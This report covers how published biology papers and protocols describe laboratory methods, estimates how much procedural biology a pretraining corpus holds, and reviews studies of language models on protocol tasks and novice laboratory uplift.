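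The result of zero out of 193 is less severe than it sounds, because one missing catalog number could be enough for an experiment to fail the test. The team also needed to match the original experiment closely, while a scientist who just wants a technique to work can often use their own lab's usual method. The team sometimes did this too. One paper had no detailed instructions for producing tumors in mice, so the team used the replicating laboratory's standard approach.

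The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or never replied. Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful, so workload doesn't explain much of the difference. One reply to a request for specific details was that "a standard procedure was used".

The project eventually completed 50 experiments. Cost and delay stopped many of the others, so this figure does not show how many were described well enough to repeat. The legal agreement to share one plasmid was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team rebuilt the plasmid.

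Full instructions did not guarantee success either. Experts reviewed the team's protocols before work began, and the journal always invited at least one original author to take part. Of the 76 experiments the laboratories then started, 51 (67%) needed changes, some as small as a different antibody concentration. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in only 21 of the 51. Errington and colleagues suggest that when a protocol does not work as written, it might lack a key step, the new laboratory might have departed from it without noticing, or the original finding might be wrong.

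The project's replication reports show that authors can describe methods better than the original papers did. *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index* gives the replication reports an average score of 7.61, compared with 3.39 for the original papers. The index scores reporting practices such as the use of standard identifiers for reagents, so a high score doesn't mean that a beginner could follow the method.

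### Missing settings and borrowed methods

More recent papers have similar gaps. In *Reporting quality of quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) methods in scientific publications*, Drude, Baselly and colleagues (2026) checked 432 genetics and plant science papers from 2021 that used qPCR, a common technique that measures how active a gene is by repeatedly copying DNA made from its RNA. Guidelines on what to report about qPCR have existed since 2009.

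Most papers identified the main materials but left out the settings. About nine in ten gave the sequences of their primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine what gets copied. But 80% of the genetics papers and 72% of the plant papers omitted the temperature at which the primers attach, and only 14% and 8%, respectively, gave catalog numbers. More than 98% did not adequately explain the procedure or any changes to it, even though the reviewers accepted a statement that the authors had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

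The reviewers did not look up methods that a paper only cited, so a reader could recover some of the missing details by looking up those citations. Such citations are very common. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* (Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues, 2024) examined papers from March 2020 for citations that replace all or part of a description, often with the words "as described previously". It found at least one possible case in 90% of 431 biology papers. This somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes citations where the paper also gave some details of its own.

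The team then followed the citations in 15 papers from biology, neuroscience and psychiatry. Sometimes they found a good description, but other sources were behind a paywall, impossible to identify, or no more detailed than the paper that cited them. Some sources cited yet another paper for the method. The typical cited source was between 6 and 11 years old, depending on the field and the type of citation, and the laboratory may have changed its method since then.

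Journals do little to discourage researchers from citing a published method instead of describing it. Standvoss and colleagues checked the policies of 465 journals and found that at most 2% in any field told authors to describe a previously published method in full. Between 4% and 8% asked them to cite it instead.

These citations are a bigger problem for a language model than for a scientist, who can follow them, borrow the book or email the author. Pretraining data includes only the documents the developer collected, and a paper usually doesn't appear next to the sources it cites.

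### How protocol sentences work

*An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (Kulkarni, Xu and colleagues, 2018) presents a corpus of 622 protocols from protocols.io for wet labs, where people work with liquids and chemicals. Ten annotators marked every action, along with 17 other types of information such as reagents, amounts, temperatures, times and devices. They then linked related items within each sentence, using 12 types of link.

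In the instruction "Add 5 µL of plasmid to the cells and incubate on ice for 30 minutes," an annotator would mark "add" and "incubate" as actions, the plasmid and cells as reagents, "5 µL" as an amount, "ice" as a location and "30 minutes" as a time. The annotator would also link the amount to the plasmid and the time to the incubation.

Most sentences in the corpus are short commands. They average 13 words, with 1.3 actions and 3.2 other marked items, so about half of the words in a typical sentence carry a label. Because the text has so little padding, extraction software or a filter that deletes a few words will probably remove something the reader needs.

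Protocols are also unusual enough to cause errors in software made for other kinds of writing. The team ran a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper articles and biomedical abstracts, and it labeled only about 60% of the action words as verbs. It labeled words like "centrifuge" and "transfer" as nouns in hundreds of cases, probably because its training text contained few commands. Corpus builders' quality filters could misclassify protocols for a similar reason.

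Many instructions make sense only in context. For 18.9% of the actions that Kulkarni's team marked, the sentence did not include the main thing that the action applied to. "Incubate for 30 minutes", for example, doesn't identify what to incubate. Tamari, Bai and colleagues (2021) filled in these missing links between actions and objects for 279 of the protocols in *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation*. Their annotators acted out each protocol in a text-based game that simulated a laboratory. The game rejected a command to chill something if the annotator hadn't chosen what to chill.

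About half of the links between actions and the objects or places they involved crossed from one sentence to another. One protocol names a vial in its first sentence and then hardly mentions it again, although every later step uses it. A reader can usually work out the object from earlier steps, so the 18.9% does not measure missing information. But if a damaged copy loses the first sentence, the later steps may stop making sense.

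Other details are missing from the whole document. Tamari and colleagues give the example of an instruction to swirl some tubes gently and then incubate them, with no speed or duration for the swirling and no temperature for the incubation. Words like "gently" and "carefully", which are too vague for a beginner or a laboratory robot, made up about 10% of the items that the annotators attached to actions.

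### How scientists change published protocols

Scientists often change a published protocol to suit their own experiment. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used such changes to build a test for language models. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. They turned each useful difference into a question, with a marking scheme based on what the scientist had done. At least two reviewers with PhDs and laboratory experience then rated each question, and the team kept only the highly rated ones. This left 149 tasks from 96 published protocols, covering areas from protein purification to cell culture.

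The test is good evidence that scientists alter published protocols in real work, but it can't show how often they do, because the team started with protocols that someone had already modified and then selected tasks for quality and difficulty. The 67% from the cancer project is closer to a rate, though it applies to demanding experiments in which the laboratories were trying to match earlier work.

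A change doesn't necessarily mean the original protocol was incomplete. A scientist might need more DNA, own a different centrifuge or have run out of a reagent. *Reproducibility*, an account of a large replication project in Brazil, describes how each laboratory rated its own departures from the planned protocol. A committee then decided whether the experiment still counted as a valid replication. Departures were very common, usually because of the cells or animals involved or local equipment and supplies.

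Changing a protocol can expose a gap that following it would not. If a student doubles the volume of bacteria in a transformation, the larger volume warms more slowly, so the original heating time may be too short. The protocol probably gives the time without explaining why it works, so the student can't tell from it that the time should change too. Sivakumar and colleagues wanted their test to cover cases like this, where one change requires another. After informally reviewing the models' mistakes, they concluded that models did worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge.

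### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people know but don't or can't fully put into words. In a transformation, it includes how hard to flick the tube when mixing and what healthy colonies look like.

The sociologist Harry Collins made the best-known case that such knowledge limits what text can teach. *Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his argument, which he based on studies of working laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s. Collins rejected what he called the algorithmic model, in which repeating an experiment is like following a recipe. He argued that any two experiments differ in endless ways, from the brand of the tubes to the time of day, and that no finite set of instructions can cover them all. In his "enculturational" model, scientists learn which differences matter by working with people who already know.

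Instructions arguably need to cover only the differences that affect the result. Biologists have done transformation so many times that they know which settings matter, but the inventors of a new method may not know. Errington and colleagues could not get one experiment past an early stage, which required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. They tried new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%. Tacit knowledge could explain this failure, but so could a problem with the original experiment.

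Collins also described the "experimenters' regress". When scientists disagree about whether an effect exists, they can't use the result to judge whether someone did the experiment properly, because they don't know what the right result is. Routine techniques mostly avoid this problem. A student whose transformation fails sees an empty plate the next day, and can change something and try again. Practice with clear feedback can therefore replace some of the instruction from a skilled colleague, although it takes time and materials.

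Some tacit knowledge can be written down. According to Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, Collins held that scientists try to make it explicit when something goes wrong or when they are teaching. Troubleshooting notes record this kind of knowledge, so a protocol that includes them should contain more of it than a research paper does. However, few of the protocols that Giraldo's team checked had troubleshooting notes.

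Video can supply some of what written methods leave out. JoVE argues that written methods often leave critical details open to interpretation, and that showing the setup, timing and technique makes them clearer. JoVE sells such videos, so it benefits if readers accept this. A fair test would give some laboratories the video and others only the text, and compare their results.

Interactive help can fill other gaps, because the reader can ask about the exact point causing trouble. The cancer project offers some indirect evidence for this. In one case, the original authors supplied the stock numbers and ages of the mice, details of the injections and a full protocol for staining and microscopy. They could write all of this down when asked, so it was not tacit knowledge, but the paper had left it out. Much of what is missing from published methods may be of this kind, and a language model could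 supply it if the details appeared elsewhere in its training data. The model would have more trouble helping a beginner who flicks the tube too hard, because the beginner might not know to mention it.

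## The share of procedural biology in a corpus

Corpus developers usually report how much text each source supplies, but seldom how much of it describes laboratory procedures. Based on published figures for the Common Pile, procedural biology makes up an estimated 2% or so of the training text for its model, Comma, though the share could be as low as 1% or as high as 4%. Nearly all of it comes from the methods sections of research papers, and very little comes from patents. Procedural biology probably makes up a much smaller share of ordinary web text.

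### Counting it directly

Researchers can count procedural biology documents in web text directly. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-trillion-token web corpus from Essential AI. A small language model labeled all 23.6 billion documents by subject, type of page and kind of knowledge. The four kinds of knowledge are factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive. A short database query could count the documents labeled both biology and procedural.

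However, that count would miss many methods sections. Each document gets one main label for its kind of knowledge and at most one more, so a paper that is a quarter methods might count as factual or conceptual. The result would also depend on how the labeling model applied the label "procedural." It was trained on labels from a larger model, and the team gave that larger model no definitions of the four terms.

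The science datasets that the team extracted from this corpus can't replace a count, because their filters can exclude protocols. The medical filter rejects pages labeled as tutorials, and a protocol could easily be labeled that way. The filter for science and technology accepts tutorials on medicine, engineering and programming, but in other sciences it accepts only academic writing, knowledge articles and news. Instructions for purifying plasmids could therefore be in the full corpus but missing from both datasets.

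### The formula

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues give the size and number of repeats of every source, which is enough for an estimate. The share that one source contributes is:

share = (U × b × p × r) ÷ T

- U is the source's unique tokens, meaning the tokens in one copy of it after filtering and deduplication.
- b is the biological fraction, the share of those tokens that are in documents about laboratory biology.
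- p is the procedural fraction, the share of the text in those biological documents that describes how to do the work or how the authors did it.
- r is the number of repeats.
- T is the total number of training tokens.

Suppose a source has 10 billion unique tokens, half of them in biology documents, and a fifth of the text in those documents is procedural. If the model trains on the source twice, the source supplies 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 2 billion tokens of procedural biology. In a trillion-token mixture, that would be 0.2%. Adding the percentages for all the sources gives the share for the whole corpus.

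Comma's main mixture has 999.3 billion tokens, and three of its sources probably contain most of the laboratory methods.

| Source | Unique tokens (billions) | Repeats | Training tokens (billions) | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 165.3 | 0.25 | 41.3 | 4.1% |
| PubMed Central | 36.8 | 1 | 36.8 | 3.7% |
| peS2o research papers | 45.7 | 6 | 273.9 | 27.4% |

These token counts are approximate. Each is the source's size in bytes divided by four, but DNA sequences and chemical names probably take more tokens than ordinary English of the same length.

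### How much of each source is biology

The peS2o papers have subject tags from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. In the main part of the collection, 24% of papers have a biology tag and 39% have a medicine tag. The papers average about 1.5 tags each, so many of them probably have both.

The biology tag doesn't match laboratory biology exactly. It presumably covers field studies of birds or forests, and it misses some laboratory experiments reported in papers tagged only as medicine. The middle case uses the 24%. The low case, 15%, assumes that more than a third of the biology papers describe no laboratory work. The high case, 40%, adds two-fifths of the medicine papers and assumes that none of those also has a biology tag.

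Many papers in PubMed Central report clinical trials or surveys of patients. Kandpal and colleagues give no subject tags for PubMed Central. If it had biology and medicine papers in the same proportion as peS2o, biology's share would range from 38%, if no paper had both tags, to 62%, if every biology paper also had a medicine tag. The estimate assumes 50%, with a low case of 40% and a high case of 60%.

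For patents, the low case is 5%, the middle case is the earlier guess of 10%, and the high case is the rough upper limit of 20%.

### How long methods sections are

In *BioTriplex*, a collection of 100 annotated papers on genes and disease, methods sections account for 138,031 of 586,781 words, or 23.5%. Only results sections contain more words in total. Methods sections average 1,551 words across the 89 papers that have one.

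Those papers are few and cover a narrow subject, but their average length of about 5,870 words is close to the peS2o average of about 5,700. Methods sections can be shorter in other fields. *Semantic Annotation of Experimental Methods in Analytical Chemistry* reports that methods sections average 978 words in 447 open-access analytical chemistry articles and 1,377 words in the *Journal of Proteome Research*, which covers the large-scale study of proteins. A 978-word section would be about 17% of a paper of average BioTriplex length.

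A longer experimental section doesn't necessarily contain more procedure. The analytical chemistry study found a "surprisingly poor" correlation between section length and the number of key steps. This may be partly because one annotation term can stand for several techniques. Methods sections also contain text that doesn't help with lab work, such as ethics approvals and statistical tests.

The middle case therefore uses the measured 23.5% for both collections of papers. The low case assumes 15%, to allow for shorter sections and for text that isn't about laboratory work. The high case assumes 30%, because results sections and figure captions sometimes include experimental details.

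This report has no comparable measurement for patents, so the estimate assumes that examples and other usable instructions make up 20% of a biological patent (low case 10%, high case 40%).

### An estimate for the Common Pile

Each cell in the table gives the low, middle and high cases, in that order. For PubMed Central, the middle case is 36.8 billion × 0.5 × 0.235, or 4.3 billion tokens.

| Source | Biological fraction | Procedural fraction | Procedural biology (billions of training tokens) |
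|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 5%, 10%, 20% (all assumed) | 10%, 20%, 40% (all assumed) | 0.2, 0.8, 3.3 |
| PubMed Central | 40%, 50%, 60% (all assumed) | 15%, 23.5%, 30% (middle measured in BioTriplex) | 2.2, 4.3, 6.6 |
| peS2o | 15%, 24.3%, 40% (middle from subject tags) | 15%, 23.5%, 30% (middle measured in BioTriplex) | 6.2, 15.6, 32.9 |
| Total | | | 8.6, 20.8, 42.8 |
| Share of mixture | | | 0.9%, 2.1%, 4.3% |

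The low total uses the lowest value for every fraction, and the high total uses the highest. Both are unlikely unless the assumptions are all wrong in the same direction.

The estimate depends most on the fraction of peS2o that is biological. Raising that fraction from 15% to 40%, with everything else at the middle values, raises the estimated share of procedural biology from 1.5% to 3.1%. Going from the lowest to the highest assumptions about patents adds only about 0.3 percentage points. Classifying peS2o papers is therefore a better way to improve the estimate than classifying patents.

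### How repeats change the ranking

Repeating sources during training changes which one supplies the most procedural biology. In the middle case, if each source were used once, PubMed Central would supply 4.3 billion tokens of it, patents 3.3 billion and peS2o 2.6 billion. With the repeats that Kandpal and colleagues chose, peS2o supplies the most, at 15.6 billion, and patents the least.

The ranking before repeats is uncertain, because slightly different assumptions about patents would put them ahead of PubMed Central. The lead of peS2o after repeats is much more certain. Even if a fifth of patents were biological and those contained only procedures, patents would supply only 8.3 billion tokens, about half the middle estimate for peS2o. PubMed Central would overtake peS2o only if its fractions were near the top of their ranges and peS2o's were near the bottom.

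The weighting of sources in the Common Pile hardly changes the overall share of procedural biology. If every source were included once, the mixture would have about 460 billion tokens, and 2.2% of them would be procedural biology, compared with 2.1% in the actual mixture. The extra weight on papers roughly cancels out the reduced weight on patents and the repetition of nonbiological sources such as computer code. A developer could therefore reweight the sources to replace most of the patent examples with methods sections while keeping the share of procedural biology about the same.

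### Adding dedicated protocols

None of the Common Pile's 30 sources is a protocol repository. Some protocols may have entered through PubMed Central, peS2o or the web pages, but the published figures do not show how many. The protocols that Liu and colleagues collected in BioProCorpus can show how much difference adding a repository would make.

The length of these protocols is the main unknown. The two protocols.io samples described earlier averaged 641 and 812 tokens, but protocols in peer-reviewed journals also have introductions, lists of materials and notes. An average of 2,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption, with a low case of 650 and a high case of 5,000. If 80% of that text is procedural, also an assumption, the 26,933 protocols contain about 43 million tokens of procedural biology in the middle case.

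If BioProCorpus were repeated six times, like the Common Pile's other small sources, it would supply about 260 million tokens. That is 0.03% of the mixture and 1.2% of all the procedural biology in it, with a range of 0.4% to 3% for the second figure. BioProCorpus would need 19 repetitions to supply as much procedural biology as patents, 100 to match PubMed Central, and more than 360 to match peS2o.

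Published protocols number about 102,000 by the earlier rough count. A developer who obtained them all and repeated them six times would have nearly 1 billion tokens of procedural biology, slightly more than the middle estimate for patents.

Protocols are a small but dense source of procedural biology. About 80% of their text would be procedural biology, compared with 12% for PubMed Central, 6% for peS2o and 2% for patents. The gap is smaller when protocols are compared only with biology papers, where methods make up 23.5% of the text. Even if only half of a protocol's text were procedural, it would still be about twice as dense as a biology paper.

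A methods section is usually longer than an entry on protocols.io. The average methods section in BioTriplex has 1,551 words, or about 2,000 tokens at peS2o's average of about 1.3 tokens per word, which is more than twice the length of the protocols.io samples. But a methods section may have to cover ten or more techniques, such as plasmid purification, cell culture, microscopy and statistics, which leaves perhaps 200 tokens for each, while a protocol can use all of its text on one.

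Density matters more in the last phase of training, when the mixture is much smaller. Comma's cool-down leaves out patents and PubMed Central and has about 37.5 billion tokens, of which 4.6 billion come from peS2o. Under the middle assumptions, those papers supply about 260 million tokens of procedural biology. The team trained on most of its small sources twice in this phase. BioProCorpus, if also used twice, would add 86 million tokens, or about a quarter of the combined total from papers and protocols. A repository that makes up a tiny share of the main phase could therefore be one of the larger sources of laboratory methods in the cool-down.

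### A check against web text

Most corpora contain far more web text than the Common Pile does. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained classifiers to sort a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. Science and technology accounts for 4.1% of the tokens and health for 6.5%. Among the formats, tutorials account for 3.6% and academic writing for 2.7%.

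Topic and format are nearly independent overall, so multiplying their two percentages gives a first guess at how often they occur together. Science and technology includes physics, mathematics and engineering as well as biology. If biology is a quarter of that category, which is an assumption, it makes up about 1% of the web sample. Tutorials and the methods sections of academic papers together make up about 4.2% of web text, so biology in these formats would be about 0.04%.

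This estimate may be too low, because academic writing is probably concentrated in scientific topics. If 40% of all academic writing on the web were laboratory biology, the total would be about 0.3%. The estimate probably also errs in the other direction, because the tutorial format includes cooking recipes, home repairs and online courses, and many biology tutorials may be school lessons with no laboratory instructions.

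Procedural biology's share of web text therefore appears to be between a seventh and a fiftieth of its share of Comma's mixture. The difference is plausible, because research papers from PubMed Central and peS2o make up 31% of Comma's mixture, about 11 times the share of academic writing in the web sample. But this comparison only partly checks the 2% estimate, since both calculations use the 23.5% from BioTriplex.

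It also suggests that leaving out the Common Pile's other sources had little effect on the estimate of 20.8 billion tokens. Those sources, which include encyclopedias, textbooks and web pages, supply about 517 billion training tokens, not counting computer code. If they were like ordinary web text, they would add between 0.2 billion and 1.6 billion tokens to the estimate.

Quality filters can considerably raise the share of procedural biology in web text. Wettig and colleagues found that keeping only the pages rated most educational by the FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%, academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%, and tutorials from 3.6% to 6.7%. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, raises all three by smaller amounts.

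Multiplying these increases together would exaggerate the effect on biology. The team kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens and did not repeat any, so no type of page could become more than about seven times as common. At that limit, the first guess of 0.04% for procedural biology would rise to 0.3%.

The classifiers also make mistakes. Their training labels came from a much larger model, and on pages where that model was confident, they agreed with it on the topic 93.5% of the time and on the format 91.8% of the time. Even a low error rate can distort the measured share of a small category. If the format classifier mislabeled just 2% of all other text as tutorials, those errors would make up more than half of the 3.6% of text labeled as tutorials.

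### What could bias the estimate

Many papers are probably in both PubMed Central and peS2o. PubMed Central would normally hold a large share of the 1.5 million openly licensed biology papers in peS2o, yet filtering and deduplication together removed only about 416,000 documents from the two collections. Deduplication could easily miss the second copy of a paper, because the collections came from different file formats and their versions can differ in tables, citations and formatting.

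A paper that survived in both collections would appear seven times in Comma's training, once from PubMed Central and six times from peS2o. This overlap means that the procedural biology tokens describe fewer distinct methods, though it doesn't change their share of the training tokens. Before repeats, the two collections contain 6.9 billion tokens of procedural biology in the middle case. If PubMed Central had every biology paper in peS2o, only 4.3 billion of those would be distinct.

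The 2% estimate counts as procedural text the sentences in methods sections that cite an earlier paper instead of describing a technique, so it overstates how much usable instruction the mixture contains. Correcting for this would require someone to read a sample of methods sections and mark the sentences that a scientist could act on.

Supplementary files have the opposite effect. Authors often move detailed methods into a separate file, which a corpus built from the main text of articles would probably not include. Those methods are absent from both the estimate and the corpus, so the 2% is still correct for Comma. A developer who also collected the supplements would have a higher share.

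The share is most uncertain for commercial models. Hojel and colleagues note that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose what was in the training data, and that disclosure is declining as datasets grow. Training sets can also be much larger. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model that Kandpal and colleagues used for comparison, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Common Pile's patents and papers contain about 10 billion unique tokens of procedural biology in the middle case, which would make up 0.03% of a 36-trillion-token run if read once and 0.17% if read six times. A company that had also licensed paywalled journals could have a higher share.

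A developer could replace these assumptions with measurements by having biologists label random passages from its corpus. In a mixture like Comma's, 10,000 passages of equal length should include about 200 of procedural biology, enough for a reasonable estimate. At a share of 0.03%, the same sample would include about three. The developer of a corpus that is mostly web text would therefore need to sample papers, patents and web pages separately and weight the results by how much of each the model is trained on.

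## What models learn from procedural text

The amount of procedural biology in a corpus is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. Researchers have studied this learning by testing finished models on laboratory protocols, giving models extra training on protocols, or letting models look protocols up while answering. A high test score shows that a model has a skill, but not which text it learned the skill from. A model that answers well when it can look up a protocol may remember very little from training.

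Current models can do much of this work, though they still make mistakes that would ruin an experiment. None of the studies measures how much of the models' skill comes from patents or protocol repositories.

### Protocol tests on 2025 models

Liu and colleagues turned their protocol collection, BioProCorpus, into a test called BioProBench and gave it to ten general-purpose models available in early 2025. Each task had about 1,000 questions. In one task, models chose a missing detail, such as the length of a spin in a plasmid protocol, from a list. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 70% right. The team's sample question has five choices, so guessing would get about 20%. Models were better at choosing the right action than the right number, possibly because research papers often leave out settings, so training data contains fewer examples of them.

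Given a protocol with its steps shuffled, Gemini restored the exact order 52% of the time. It put about nine in ten pairs of steps in the right order, so many of its failures were near misses. All the models struggled to find mistakes that had been deliberately added. The best was right 65% of the time on true-or-false questions, and GPT-4 Turbo caught only 16% of the mistakes. Models that spotted a mistake often gave the wrong reason for it.

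Writing a protocol was the hardest task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best but recovered just under 43% of the original steps, and no model had more than 32% of its own steps match the original. The team used software to judge whether two steps were close enough in meaning to match. An equally good protocol from another laboratory would lose points for having different steps, while a step with the right action but the wrong temperature might still count.

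### Newer models and harder tests

In August 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues published results for nine newer models on BenchBench-Protocol, their test of realistic changes to published protocols. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten attempts at each question raised Opus 5's score to about 75%, but a scientist would have to know which attempt was best.

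The newer test has different and deliberately difficult tasks, so comparing these scores with BioProBench's doesn't show whether models have improved. The test doesn't measure memory either, because the models had the original protocol and internet access. No scientists took the test, so it is unclear whether 59.2% is better or worse than an experienced biologist would score. Refusals scored zero, which could lower the score of a model able to answer correctly.

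In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on 750 research tasks, some of which involved designing protocols. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but reached the pass mark, generally 70% of a task's points, on only 36.1% of tasks. Average scores can make models look more reliable than they are, because a protocol that is 60% right may not work at all.

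The newest of these tests, *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, October 2026), tested models on planning the construction of plasmids without web access. In 50 of the 65 tasks, a simulator ran the model's protocol and passed it only if the protocol produced exactly the right plasmid. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 30.6%, and the other seven systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. Astra solved 36 of the 50 simulator tasks at least once in ten attempts, so it often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it consistently.

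Many of the failed plans were mostly correct. A common error was choosing two primers that each matched the right DNA but could not work together in the same reaction. Models may learn little about this problem from published protocols, which usually list primers that already work together.

### Looking protocols up

Liu's team also built a retrieval system that searches BioProCorpus and gives the model relevant passages along with the question, so the model can use the protocols without being trained on them.

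| Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a missing detail | 70% | 85% |
| Restoring the exact order of steps | 52% | 71% |
| Judging whether a step contains a mistake | 65% | 82% |
| Recovering the original steps when writing a protocol | 43% | 62% |
| Protocol questions from LAB-Bench, an outside test | 60% | 64% |

The gains were large on BioProBench but small on LAB-Bench, where four percentage points on 108 questions is about four more correct answers. BioProBench's questions come from the same collection that the system searches, so a search could return the protocol behind a question and the model could copy the answer. The LAB-Bench result is therefore probably a better guide to how much retrieval helps with an unfamiliar protocol. Even on BioProBench, the system missed 38% of the steps when it wrote protocols.

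A model trained without any protocols might be worse at understanding the passages it found, but Liu's team didn't test such a model.

### Training a model on protocols

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Thoth, a model trained to write protocols. The researchers gathered more than 23,000 protocols from sources including *Nature Protocols*, Bio-protocol and protocols.io, and kept about 12,000 after removing near-duplicates, incomplete entries and very long documents. They used GPT-5 Chat to turn these into a question-and-answer dataset called SciRecipe.

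The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, in three stages. The first stage used protocols as plain text, much like pretraining. The second used exercises that taught the model to plan each step before writing it. For a transformation, the plan for one step might list the action "incubate", the object "cells" and the settings "on ice" and "30 minutes", which the model would then write out as a sentence. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training favors the ones that score well. The score depended on the number of steps, their order, and whether the materials and settings matched a reference answer.

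Training raised Thoth's average score from 34.3 to 52.1 on a test the team made from 400 separately processed protocols. ChatGPT-4o, the best of the other companies' models, scored 48.4. After training, 25.5% of Thoth's answers matched the reference sequence of actions exactly, up from 11.2%. Thoth also improved by an average of 10.9 points on three outside tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, so its gains extended beyond the team's own test.

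However, the team's test seems to give higher scores to answers that resemble the reference. GPT-5 scored 32.8, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B, a far less capable model. One question was how to fix and stain clusters of cells, but the four-step reference answer contains no staining. Grok 4 included the staining in a 13-step answer, which Sun and colleagues present as a case of overthinking. Thoth had an advantage over the other models because its reinforcement learning had rewarded many of the features that the test measures.

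The team also trained a version without the plain-text stage. Including that stage raised the average score by only 1.44 points. This result comes closest to measuring what protocols add in pretraining, but it probably understates their value because the later stages used exercises made from protocols. Those exercises also drew on protocols beyond SciRecipe's 12,000. The second stage used about 51,000 exercises from SciRecipe and 247,000 from BioProBench.

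### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also start with a model's answer and look for the training documents that influenced it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the study of simple mathematics described earlier, used influence functions. These estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had been given more or less weight in training. This doesn't require retraining the model, but ranking a whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so the team searched a sample of 5 million documents.

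*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of factual questions for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% for one with 35 billion. For mathematics questions, these documents almost never contained the answer, and each document had less influence. The paper concludes that the models had learned general methods from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers.

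Laboratory protocols probably require both kinds of learning. A model could learn from hundreds of accounts that bacteria have to be burst open before a centrifuge can separate out the debris. The recipe for a particular buffer is more like a fact, and the model may depend on the few documents that give it. If so, removing a repository would harm a model's knowledge of exact settings more than its knowledge of the general sequence of steps. The study included no biology questions, so this is only a hypothesis.

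Identifying the document behind an answer is also hard, even when researchers know that the model was trained on it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, further trained nine models on a collection called FakeWiki and then tried to match their answers to the supporting articles. On average, the best standard search method placed the right article in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model that the team trained for the task reached 52.2%. Tracing a plasmid method would probably be harder, because many documents describe it in similar words.

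*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Even accurate tracing therefore wouldn't settle which text a developer should add.

### Testing one source at a time

The most direct way to measure what patents or protocol repositories contribute would be to train two models on corpora that are identical except that one leaves out the source in question. No experiment described here made this comparison. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on single sources, including patents, but tested them on common sense and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology based on its content, regardless of source.

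The result of such an experiment would depend on what replaced the missing source. If the developer replaced protocols with news articles, the second model would be trained on less biology text overall and could do worse for that reason alone. Replacing them with the same amount of text from methods sections would better test whether step-by-step instructions are especially useful.

The test questions would have to come from protocols that were not in either model's training data. Otherwise, the model trained on the repository might do better just by reproducing memorized answers. BioProBench would be a poor choice for testing the value of protocols.io, for example, because more than a third of its protocols come from that site.

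Another problem is that BioProCorpus would be such a small part of a main training mixture like the Common Pile's that its effect could be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. Adding the protocols only during the cool-down should give a clearer result. It would also take much less compute, because both models could share the same main phase.

### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

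Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who used mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. One tested them on written and computer tasks, the other tested them on real laboratory work, and the results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate when they had access to models. With models, they also beat experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices didn't always know what to ask or which answers to trust.

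The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from three leading companies, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together represented a dual-use workflow, including pipetting, cell culture and molecular cloning. They received safety training but no protocols or technical guidance, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

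Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people. The individual tasks showed some signs of benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

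So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

Experts had expected a larger benefit. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 skilled forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology, conducted before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 27% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

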